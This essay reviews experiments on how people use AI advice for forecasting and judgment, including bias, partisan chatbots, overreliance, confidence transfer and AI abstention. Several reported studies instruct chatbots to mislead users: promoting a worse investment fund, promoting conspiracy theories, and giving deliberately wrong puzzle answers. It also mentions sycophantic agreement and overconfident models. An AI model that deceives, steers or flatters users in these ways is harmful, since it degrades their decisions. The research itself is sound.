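The best-known trial of AI-assisted forecasting took place in November 2023, with models that are now obsolete. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six figures for the end of that year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean in December and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Two groups could consult a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which was instructed to forecast like a superforecaster for one group and to be overconfident and neglect base rates for the other. The control group could consult an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

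| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Over all six questions, people with the careful assistant did 24% better than the control group, and people with the overconfident one did 28% better. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. The Bitcoin question largely explains why the careful assistant had no advantage. Without it, the improvements were 41% and 29%, and the careful assistant was significantly better. Schoenegger and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the overall improvement.

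Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly, its forecast for Mediterranean migrants was almost six times the true figure. Yet people who used it did no worse on that question than the control group, so either they did not copy its forecast or they got a better one in conversation. People could enter any number, and some answers were so extreme that the researchers trimmed them before comparing the groups. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from learning roughly how large a figure should be. A fan estimating her team's chance of winning doesn't need that help, because she already knows the answer lies between 0% and 100%.

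The trial tested accuracy and doesn't show that wishful thinking fell. The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth, but not whether it erred toward what the person wanted, and most people had no side to support in the questions. Accuracy can also improve while a bias stays the same. The fan whose forecasts run 15 points too high, with a spread of 10 points, has a mean squared error of 15² + 10² = 325. If a chatbot halves the spread by helping her weigh injuries and past results more consistently, the error falls 23%, to 15² + 5² = 250, but her forecasts still run 15 points too high on average. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that the trial does not isolate the reason for the gain.

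A newer pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the model. The analysis included 77 people who worked in teams of three to forecast events listed on Polymarket. Some had access to one of four language models, and Ming grouped these people by how they had used it.

| How people forecast | Number of people | Average Brier score |
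|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The nine people in the third row resemble a fan who starts with 70% and asks a chatbot whether that sounds right. They did worse on average than people without a model, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Ming thinks they used the model to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. But the nine may come from as few as three teams, and they may have been poor forecasters to begin with, since nobody assigned them to use the model this way. Like the larger trial, the pilot measured accuracy on questions where most people had no favourite.

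### Biases without a wish

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested four well-known biases separately. The study had 3,793 adults in the UK and the US work through short scenarios. Some had no chatbot, some could choose to open one, and some had to send it at least one message before answering. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

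To measure each bias, BIT varied a detail that should not have affected the answer. In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting before a library offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid a non-refundable $300 for the hotel room, and half had paid $30. In the outcome-bias scenario, a taxi driver chose a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that makes them late 15% of the time. Participants learned that the passenger had caught or missed the flight, then chose a route for the next trip. In the anchoring test, they saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before estimating how many babies are born in the US each day. The decoy test added a clearly inferior magazine subscription to a menu of two.

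| Bias | Measure | No chatbot | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra share keeping the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share switching to the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate with the higher number | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect | Fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

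The first three biases shrank, though perhaps for different reasons. A chatbot can supply the true number of births, about 9,900 a day, so people no longer have to guess. But it can't look up the result of Saturday's match before it is played. The taxi result is more relevant to a fan, because a driver who abandons the better route after one missed flight makes the same mistake as a fan who stops trusting a good model after one upset. Advice made this mistake much less common in the taxi case.

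The chatbot made the decoy effect worse. BIT found that the chatbot often identified the decoy correctly and explained that decoys push people toward the most expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the logical choice. When there was no decoy, it sometimes warned that the expensive option was a trick to make the cheap one look good.

When people could choose whether to open the chatbot, only anchoring clearly decreased. BIT also tested a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers, and it did not clearly reduce any of the four biases. After BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone a new sunk-cost problem about a cinema ticket, people who had used the chatbot did no better than the rest.

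These results are less reliable than the large sample suggests, because many participants dropped out. About 94% of those without a chatbot finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it. BIT calculated that under the worst assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The participants also had no team or party to defend in these scenarios, so the results show at most that advice can reduce errors that neutral people also make.

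### Congenial news and slanted assistants

An experiment from before ChatGPT, reported in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022), came closer to testing motivated reasoning. The 477 participants each read a short article for or against gender-neutral language, a divisive subject in Germany. The byline named either a human journalist or a news algorithm, although people had written all the articles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was.

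Readers trusted an article about 1.2 points more when they agreed with it. An AI byline narrowed this gap by about 0.6 points, but only by lowering trust in articles that readers agreed with. This was an improvement, because the bias, measured against readers with no opinion on the subject, was too much trust in those articles. Wischnewski and Krämer attribute the drop in trust to a general distrust of AI authors, but that should have lowered trust in opposing articles as well.

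If the same holds for forecasts, an AI label might make a fan doubt a welcome forecast of 80% without making an unwelcome forecast of 40% more believable. But the experiment measured how much readers trusted a text, not whether they changed their minds. It also could not separate what readers wanted to be true from what they already believed.

Distrust of AI might also help people notice their own biases. Rubin and Benbasat (2025), in *Evidence for enhanced bias-control when using AI recommendations*, suggest that people watch for bias more carefully in advice from an AI than from a human expert, because they have heard so much about biased AI, and that they then correct for their own bias too. Initial results from their online experiment supported this. Theirs is the only one of these studies to apply the theory of motivated reasoning directly to AI recommendations, but the published abstract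 gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In a larger set of trials, reported in *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o that were either neutral or openly partisan. People with partisan assistants performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with neutral ones. The benefit was larger when the assistant's views opposed their own. However, participants underestimated how much the partisan assistants helped and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. They judged the assistants' usefulness more accurately when they used two whose political leanings lay on either side of their own.

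The proposed explanation is that people tend to accept a neutral assistant's answer without thinking, but check an answer that is obviously slanted. A warning about bias also made people argue more in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but it left more of them with a misconception. Suspicion seems to help when it leads people to examine the evidence, and to hurt when it gives them a reason to dismiss good advice. A fan could ask one chatbot to argue for her team and another to argue for its opponent, but the trials tested how people evaluate information, so they don't show that this would improve her forecast.

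In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found that a chatbot's political slant had little effect on how much it changed people's trust in headlines. Their 705 participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. There were two chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1. One drew on left-leaning news sources and conveyed left-leaning principles, while the other used right-leaning sources and principles. Trust rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly called a headline true and fell by about 0.8 points when it correctly called one false. The perceived distance between the participant's politics and the chatbot's mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other party, and its effect there was small.

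These chatbots had to consult fact-checking organisations where possible, which may have made their verdicts more persuasive and more similar. The study measured how well people's trust in headlines matched the headlines' accuracy. Many participants presumably wanted some of the headlines to be true, but they were not asked about this.

### Partisan beliefs about facts

Several trials published in 2026 tried to change beliefs that divide the parties or concern their leaders. In most of them, the chatbots had instructions to refute a claim rather than offer a neutral forecast.

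Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment began within days of the event, when little was known. People who discussed their theory with a chatbot believed it about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than people who discussed something unrelated, and about 6 points less than people who read a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the chatbot had few facts to offer, it relied more on pointing out how much was still unknown.

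Republicans began with stronger conspiracy beliefs in both cases, but the effect did not differ reliably between the parties. The evidence that the effect lasted is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was found near Trump, and people who had talked to the chatbot about the earlier attack were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no detectable difference to beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, though general conspiracy beliefs were 3 points lower.

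People who distrust AI may respond about as well as people who trust it. In one study reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), talking to a chatbot lowered conspiracy beliefs by about 9 points among people with relatively low trust in generative AI and by 12 points among those with relatively high trust. The study had 903 participants, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

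*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which surveyed 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some used a chatbot or read an AI-written article that warned them about false rumours, such as claims that non-citizens were voting in numbers that could decide a state. The rest received similar material on an unrelated subject. Everyone then read articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10. The warnings lowered agreement by 0.32 points immediately, and the reduction was 0.20 points in a follow-up after the election. Articles worked about as well as chatbots, although the trial had too few article readers to detect a small difference.

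Before the warnings, Republicans' average agreement with the rumours was about 7.0 and Democrats' was about 2.5, so a reduction of 0.32 is small beside the 4.5-point gap. The reduction also did little to close that gap, because agreement fell immediately among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. A chatbot that lowers everyone's belief by the same amount corrects an error that both parties share, but the difference between them remains. Reducing partisan bias would bring the two sides closer together, as happened to people with opposite leanings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

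In the same trial, Linegar and colleagues also asked voters how confident they were that the country's ballots would be counted accurately. The warnings raised this confidence by 0.16 points. After Trump won, the difference between Republicans' confidence and other voters' shifted by roughly a full point in the Republicans' favour, and the effect of the warnings was no longer distinguishable from zero. Voters may have learned something from an election without a serious dispute, but that should have reassured both parties. This unplanned comparison suggests that getting the outcome they wanted can change people's factual beliefs several times as much as AI-written material does.

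Two further studies measured how accurate people's beliefs were, rather than how much their wishes influenced those beliefs. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the same election. Messages from a model adapted to each person's profile moved beliefs toward the truth. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party about environmental policy. Afterwards they estimated that party's real views more accurately. Democrats started with larger misperceptions and improved by 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for Republicans. Overestimating how extreme one's opponents are may be partly motivated, but it may also come from having met few of them.

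Talking with an AI can also reduce people's false beliefs without making them better judges. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), 67 people spent a month classifying news items as real or fake and discussing their answers with an AI system. The conversations reduced their false beliefs but built no lasting skill at spotting fake items. BIT similarly found no carry-over.

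### When the advice is wrong

In most of these trials the researchers arranged for the advice to be good, so people who followed it did well whether or not they could judge its quality. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues made some mistakes, and these also changed people's minds. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. When a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust in it rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The researchers didn't choose which headlines the chatbots would get wrong, and these may also have been harder for people to judge.

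Experimenters have also instructed chatbots to mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models instructed to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as models instructed to refute one lowered it. The harm was reversible, and very large changes of mind were more common when the model was refuting the theory.

The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment with money. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people decide how much to invest in each of six periods and then choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For a purchase of x units, with a purchase charge of β and a final charge of α, the payout is proportional to:

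(x − β)(1 − α)

A person who invests 45 units each time gets (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 from the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 from the second, before any change in the index. At 100 units, the second fund is better, returning 91.2 compared with 89.2. The index multiplies both figures equally, so one fund is always better for a given investment, regardless of the market or the investor's attitude to risk. Researchers can therefore tell for certain whether advice improved a choice.

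Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others had to exchange messages with an adviser, and the researchers decided at random which fund the adviser would promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80% | 49% |

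The neutral-looking chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It ran on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund 99% of the time when researchers asked it to. Averaged over good and bad advice, 61% of investors chose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. So the chatbot's influence didn't depend on investors being able to tell whether it was right, although they could have checked with two multiplications.

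Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot. Investors who received its advice knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but not which choice would trigger it. This disclosure made no detectable difference. It indicated that the advice might be slanted but not in which direction, much like the general warning about AI bias that had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

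This study tested how well investors chose between two funds, and they had no reason to hope that either one was better. A fan might be more likely to resist bad advice that went against her team and to accept bad advice that favoured it. She also couldn't calculate whether a 40% forecast is right.

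## When does following the model become overreliance?

A fan can overrely on a model by giving its forecast too much weight or by adopting its answer when she should have suspended judgment. The experiment with the two investment funds couldn't detect a failure to suspend judgment, because investors had to choose one of the funds.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and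 the model almost always got them wrong.

The model replied live in the first experiment, while participants in the other four saw replies it had given earlier. In the fifth experiment, a reply appeared with every question whether or not the participant wanted one. The table shows the share of questions on which participants suspended judgment.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
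|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (AI reply always shown) | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth (AI reply always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right. Among unpaid participants, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. So some people must have followed the model instead of giving a correct answer they already had or would have reached by themselves.

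They were also much more confident. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People presumably have little confidence when they answer "I don't know", but this could explain only a small part of the difference. People without AI suspended judgment on 17% of the questions in this experiment, and even if they rated their confidence at zero each time, their average for the other questions would have been below 36.

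Paying for accuracy helped a little. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. When they could choose whether to consult the model, they did so less often than unpaid participants, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment. In all three experiments with payment, people with AI got more answers right when they were paid. In the last two, they also suspended judgment more often, though still far less than people without AI.

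In the fourth experiment, paid participants lost more money with AI than without it. Those without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, so they lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

### An adviser chosen to be wrong

People with access to the model said "I don't know" less often. If the model had usually been right, they would have had good reason to, because they would have known more. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out that explanation by using a model that was nearly always wrong. Their experiments show that a wrong answer can be enough to stop people from suspending judgment, and that people often don't notice the error.

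It's less clear that participants were being unreasonable. In the unpaid groups a wrong answer cost nothing, so they had no financial reason to hold back. In the paid groups, someone who believed that an answer had a probability p of being correct could expect to earn:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive whenever p is above one half. A participant who thought the model was right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents from each answer she copied. That belief wasn't absurd, because three leading models that the researchers tried in July 2026 often answered the same questions correctly, except the one about Monica's vehicle. Some participants may have relied on the model appropriately, given what they could have known, and been unlucky in the questions they got.

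On the other hand, participants never learned the assistant's name and had no record of its accuracy on questions like these. An average confidence of 76 is a lot of trust to place in an unknown adviser. The experiments don't show how often people overrely on AI in ordinary use, where it is right much more often, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested suspension with a reliable adviser. The experiments used only one kind of question and very small payments.

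A forecast can express doubt as a probability, but a fan still has to decide whether she knows enough to act on it. Suppose she has never watched either team in a lower-league match. On her own, she wouldn't make a forecast or bet. If a chatbot uses an old league table to give the home team a 55% chance of winning, a $10 bet at even odds appears to be worth an average profit of $1. She now has a reason to bet, though she still knows little about the match and the chatbot's forecast is based on little evidence.

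### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested an adviser that was sometimes right. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator to check a bill.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

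In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

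People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone also gave wrong answers more than half the time. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed wrong advice as having surrendered, but some may have worked out the same wrong answer first. A rough correction is to divide the 14.3-point fall in accuracy by the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong. This gives 27 points, so when people sought advice and it was wrong, it seems to have changed about a quarter of their answers from right to wrong.

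About half the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, roughly 5 points more than people without it. Their confidence rose by about 12 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was correct and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. A fan who consults a model just before kickoff may likewise have too little time to notice an error.

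In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, while other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious of AI in general. Because they got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which helped. A fan may have a lot of money at stake, but a match result gives her much poorer feedback than the answer to a puzzle.

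Cognitive surrender describes how someone reaches an answer, so it isn't necessarily overreliance. Shaw and Nave say it can even be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. For the fan whose forecasts run 15 points too high, adopting an unbiased model's forecast removes most of the error. Surrender hurts her accuracy more in matches where she has private information, because someone who has stopped thinking about the match is unlikely to check whether the model's forecast accounts for the goalkeeper's illness.

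### Copying the model and confirming a guess

In Ming's pilot, small teams forecast events listed on Polymarket. This is closer to the fan's situation than answering film questions or solving puzzles. Ming calls people who mostly adopted the model's answer "Automators", those who used it to check a guess "Validators", and those who reasoned back and forth with it "Cyborgs". The table shows the results for each group, along with the scores of the models and the market. Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 25.

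| Forecaster | Number of people | Scaled Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Copied the model | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |
| Reasoned with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 | – |
| Market price | – | 3.5 | – |

People who copied the model did better than people without one, but worse than the models alone. The four models' scores ranged from 4.6 for the two strongest to 7.1 for the weakest, so anyone who submitted a model's forecasts unchanged should have scored in that range. The copiers must have made the forecasts worse by changing them, received worse ones by asking differently, or, because each team answered only 10 of the 30 questions, been given harder ones.

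Ming says that people who reasoned with the model matched or exceeded the market, but their average was slightly worse, at 3.8 compared with the market's 3.5. The gap is small enough to be chance, but that is no evidence that they beat the market. Ming plans a larger replication that controls when people make their forecasts relative to the market price, which matters because a later forecast can use newer information.

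The differences between the groups are uncertain too. Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, based on how they had worked. The nine who reasoned with the model scored much higher than other model users on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to take another person's perspective. Among people without a model, those who scored higher on these traits tended to forecast more accurately. So the nine might have forecast well however they used the model, or without it.

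Ming also treated teammates as independent, although they discussed the questions together. If the nine people who used the model to confirm a guess came from three teams, and teammates scored about the same, the study would have three independent results for this style instead of nine. The confidence interval should then be at least √3 (about 1.7) times as wide, running from about 13 to 51. That range includes the 14.7 scored by people without a model, so the pilot can't establish that seeking confirmation made anyone worse.

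Even so, the pilot helps distinguish two ways of misusing a model. A fan can copy its 40% forecast, which removes her bias but also discards her private information and any doubts she had about the model. Or she can use the model to justify the 70% she already wanted to believe, which leaves her bias in place and makes her more confident in it.

Weight on advice is better at detecting when people copy the model than when they use it to ratify their own forecasts. Suppose a fan gives her team a 70% chance of winning, then asks for the model's forecast. If it is 40% and she finds a reason to stay at 70%, her weight on advice is 0, which looks like underreliance. If the model's forecast is also 70%, the weight is undefined. In either case, she may believe she has tested her forecast and bet more on her team as a result.

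Agreement is weak evidence if she would have dismissed disagreement, or if sycophancy made the model agree. She can check how often the model agrees with her. Suppose her forecasts run 15 points too high on average, the model's are unbiased, and both have independent, normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her forecast then exceeds the model's by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the model's forecast should be at least as high as hers only about one time in seven. If a chatbot endorses her optimism in most weeks, she should suspect either the chatbot or the way she asks.

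Shaw and Nave's puzzles can't distinguish between the two mistakes. Someone who entered the chatbot's wrong answer may have copied it without thinking, or may have already had that answer in mind and taken the chatbot's agreement as proof. The film questions are better evidence of copying, since few people would have come up with the model's invented details on their own.

Copying the model and using it to ratify a guess need different remedies. To avoid copying, a fan can write down her own forecast and reasons before consulting the model. This doesn't prevent ratifying, because the people in Ming's pilot who used the model for confirmation also started with a guess. To avoid ratifying, she would need to decide beforehand how much weight to give the model, so that she can't lower it when the answer disappoints her.

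Another possible remedy for copying is a model that prompts people to reason about the question and never supplies a forecast. Ming tested one with a separate group of 30 people. Those who would otherwise have copied scored 14.9, about the same as people without a model and worse than the 10.4 of those who could copy. Nine of the 30 reasoned with the model, and they scored 4.2. That share (30%) was higher than in the main group (nine of 42, or 21%), but the difference could easily be chance. Users rated this version only 1 or 2 out of 10.

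Withholding the forecast therefore kept people from copying it, but also from benefiting from it. A fan with a strong bias and no private information would do better by copying a good model, and prompts to think harder might only help her find better arguments for her 70% estimate.

### Confidence that passes to the user

People can also pick up a model's confidence without its accuracy. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI model and 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time. The model was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants' own predictions were right about 64% of the time.

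While people worked with the model, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the model's, which was 80.4%. They rated their confidence before seeing the model's answer to each question, so they could not have been responding to that answer. Their confidence stayed closer to the model's when they went back to working alone, although they had become no more accurate.

Li and colleagues found that this shift affected people's calibration, and warn that it can make calibration worse. If someone is right 64% of the time but always claims to be 80% sure, her Brier score is 0.64 × 0.2² + 0.36 × 0.8², or 0.256, which is slightly worse than if she said 50% every time. If she claimed to be 64% sure, she would score 0.230 with the same predictions.

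When participants learned after each prediction whether they were right, their confidence moved less toward the model's. In the final stage, the distance between the two was no longer significantly different from the distance at the start. Everyone in the experiment worked with the model, so some of the overall change could have come from practice. The model's average confidence was also the same for everyone, so we don't know whether a less confident model would have made people less confident.

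The risk for a fan is that reading a model's confident forecasts for weeks makes her more certain about matches it hasn't forecast. A single confident forecast is less of a problem. If the model is well calibrated, she should be surer of a result it gives a 90% chance than of one it gives 60%. People responded this way in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rating their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was less certain.

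Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. The prediction made their answers more accurate but left their confidence about the same. The explanation then raised their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81 without further improving accuracy.

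*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two studies of how people judge answers when using a language model. In an experiment with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems from a law-school admission test. Access to a language model improved their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. A chatbot's 40% forecast may deserve no more weight with six reasons attached than without them, unless the user checks the reasons.

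Adopting a model's confidence does more harm if the model is overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They tended to be most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One of their tests resembles forecasting. The models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated a 34% chance of being right, but the true probability was about 10%.

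Over the whole life-table test, the average confidence of models designed to reason step by step was much closer to their average accuracy. They averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't show how well calibrated current models are. But they suggest that a fan should look for a record of a model's calibration on similar questions before she trusts its stated confidence.

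With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a badly calibrated model. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence. Their predictions steadily improved, whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They even learned to interpret an AI that was less accurate when its stated confidence was higher. But they had many trials, and the answers were plainly right or wrong. A fan who checks one forecast a week would learn much more slowly.

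### When the model declines to answer

A model could avoid passing on false confidence by declining to answer when it has too little information, but users might then trust it less or stop listening to it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond when an AI declines to answer. In the experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their minds.

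One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues actually chose those two at random. Each decision had two good options, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them, so its advice was equally sound in both groups.

The last two decisions came with advice for everyone. The table shows how often people switched to the option that the AI recommended.

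| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. Everyone else became slightly less receptive, which could be due to chance, though the difference between the two groups probably isn't. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response depended on whether they considered themselves experts, as many devoted fans presumably do.

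The AI's abstention seems to have kept the experts receptive to its advice rather than making them more receptive. Among experts whose first choice was poor, the share who took the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if it always advised, and went from 60.6% to 67.2% if it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions. An exploratory analysis also suggested that abstention improved the experts' final choices compared with everyone else's.

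Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people with firm opinions because they have to compare each recommendation with their own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance, leaving most of the rise unexplained.

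Because all the advice was sound, the experiment is mainly evidence about underreliance. It can't show whether abstention protects people from bad advice, which is the usual reason for wanting a model to abstain. A forecasting model would presumably abstain when it had found little information about a match, so a fan could learn something from the abstention about how hard the match was to predict, which isn't possible when abstentions are random.

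Participants also had to choose an option when the AI gave no advice. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who delegate judgment to a model that always answers may lose the habit of suspending judgment themselves. If so, a model that sometimes responded "I don't know" might help people suspend judgment too. Researchers could test this by repeating the film experiments with a model that declines to answer some questions and seeing whether people then suspend judgment or guess.

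## Which judgments should a person keep?

So far, the fan has kept her own forecast and weighed it against the model's. Some philosophers think that once she recognises a better judge, she should stop using her own reasons altogether. Even if they are right about forecasts, she still has to decide what she values, how much risk to take and whether she knows enough to answer.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

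The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the pre-emption view to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs. *Epistemic Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

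Lackey (2018) sets out Raz's main argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before criticising it. Suppose the fan predicts winners, is wrong more often than the model, and leans toward the model's picks without always adopting them. She is then wrong as often as the model when she ends up agreeing with it, and as often as before when she still disagrees. So she can match the model's record only by always following it. Zagzebski supports this with experiments on flashing lights. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

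Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available. The formula for weighting forecasts shows how much depends on this. Suppose the fan has only information that the model also has, and handles it less consistently. Her error is then the model's error plus some unrelated error of her own, so the covariance C equals s_m², and the best weight on the model is:

w = (b² + s_h² − s_m²) / (b² + s_h² + s_m² − 2s_m²) = 1

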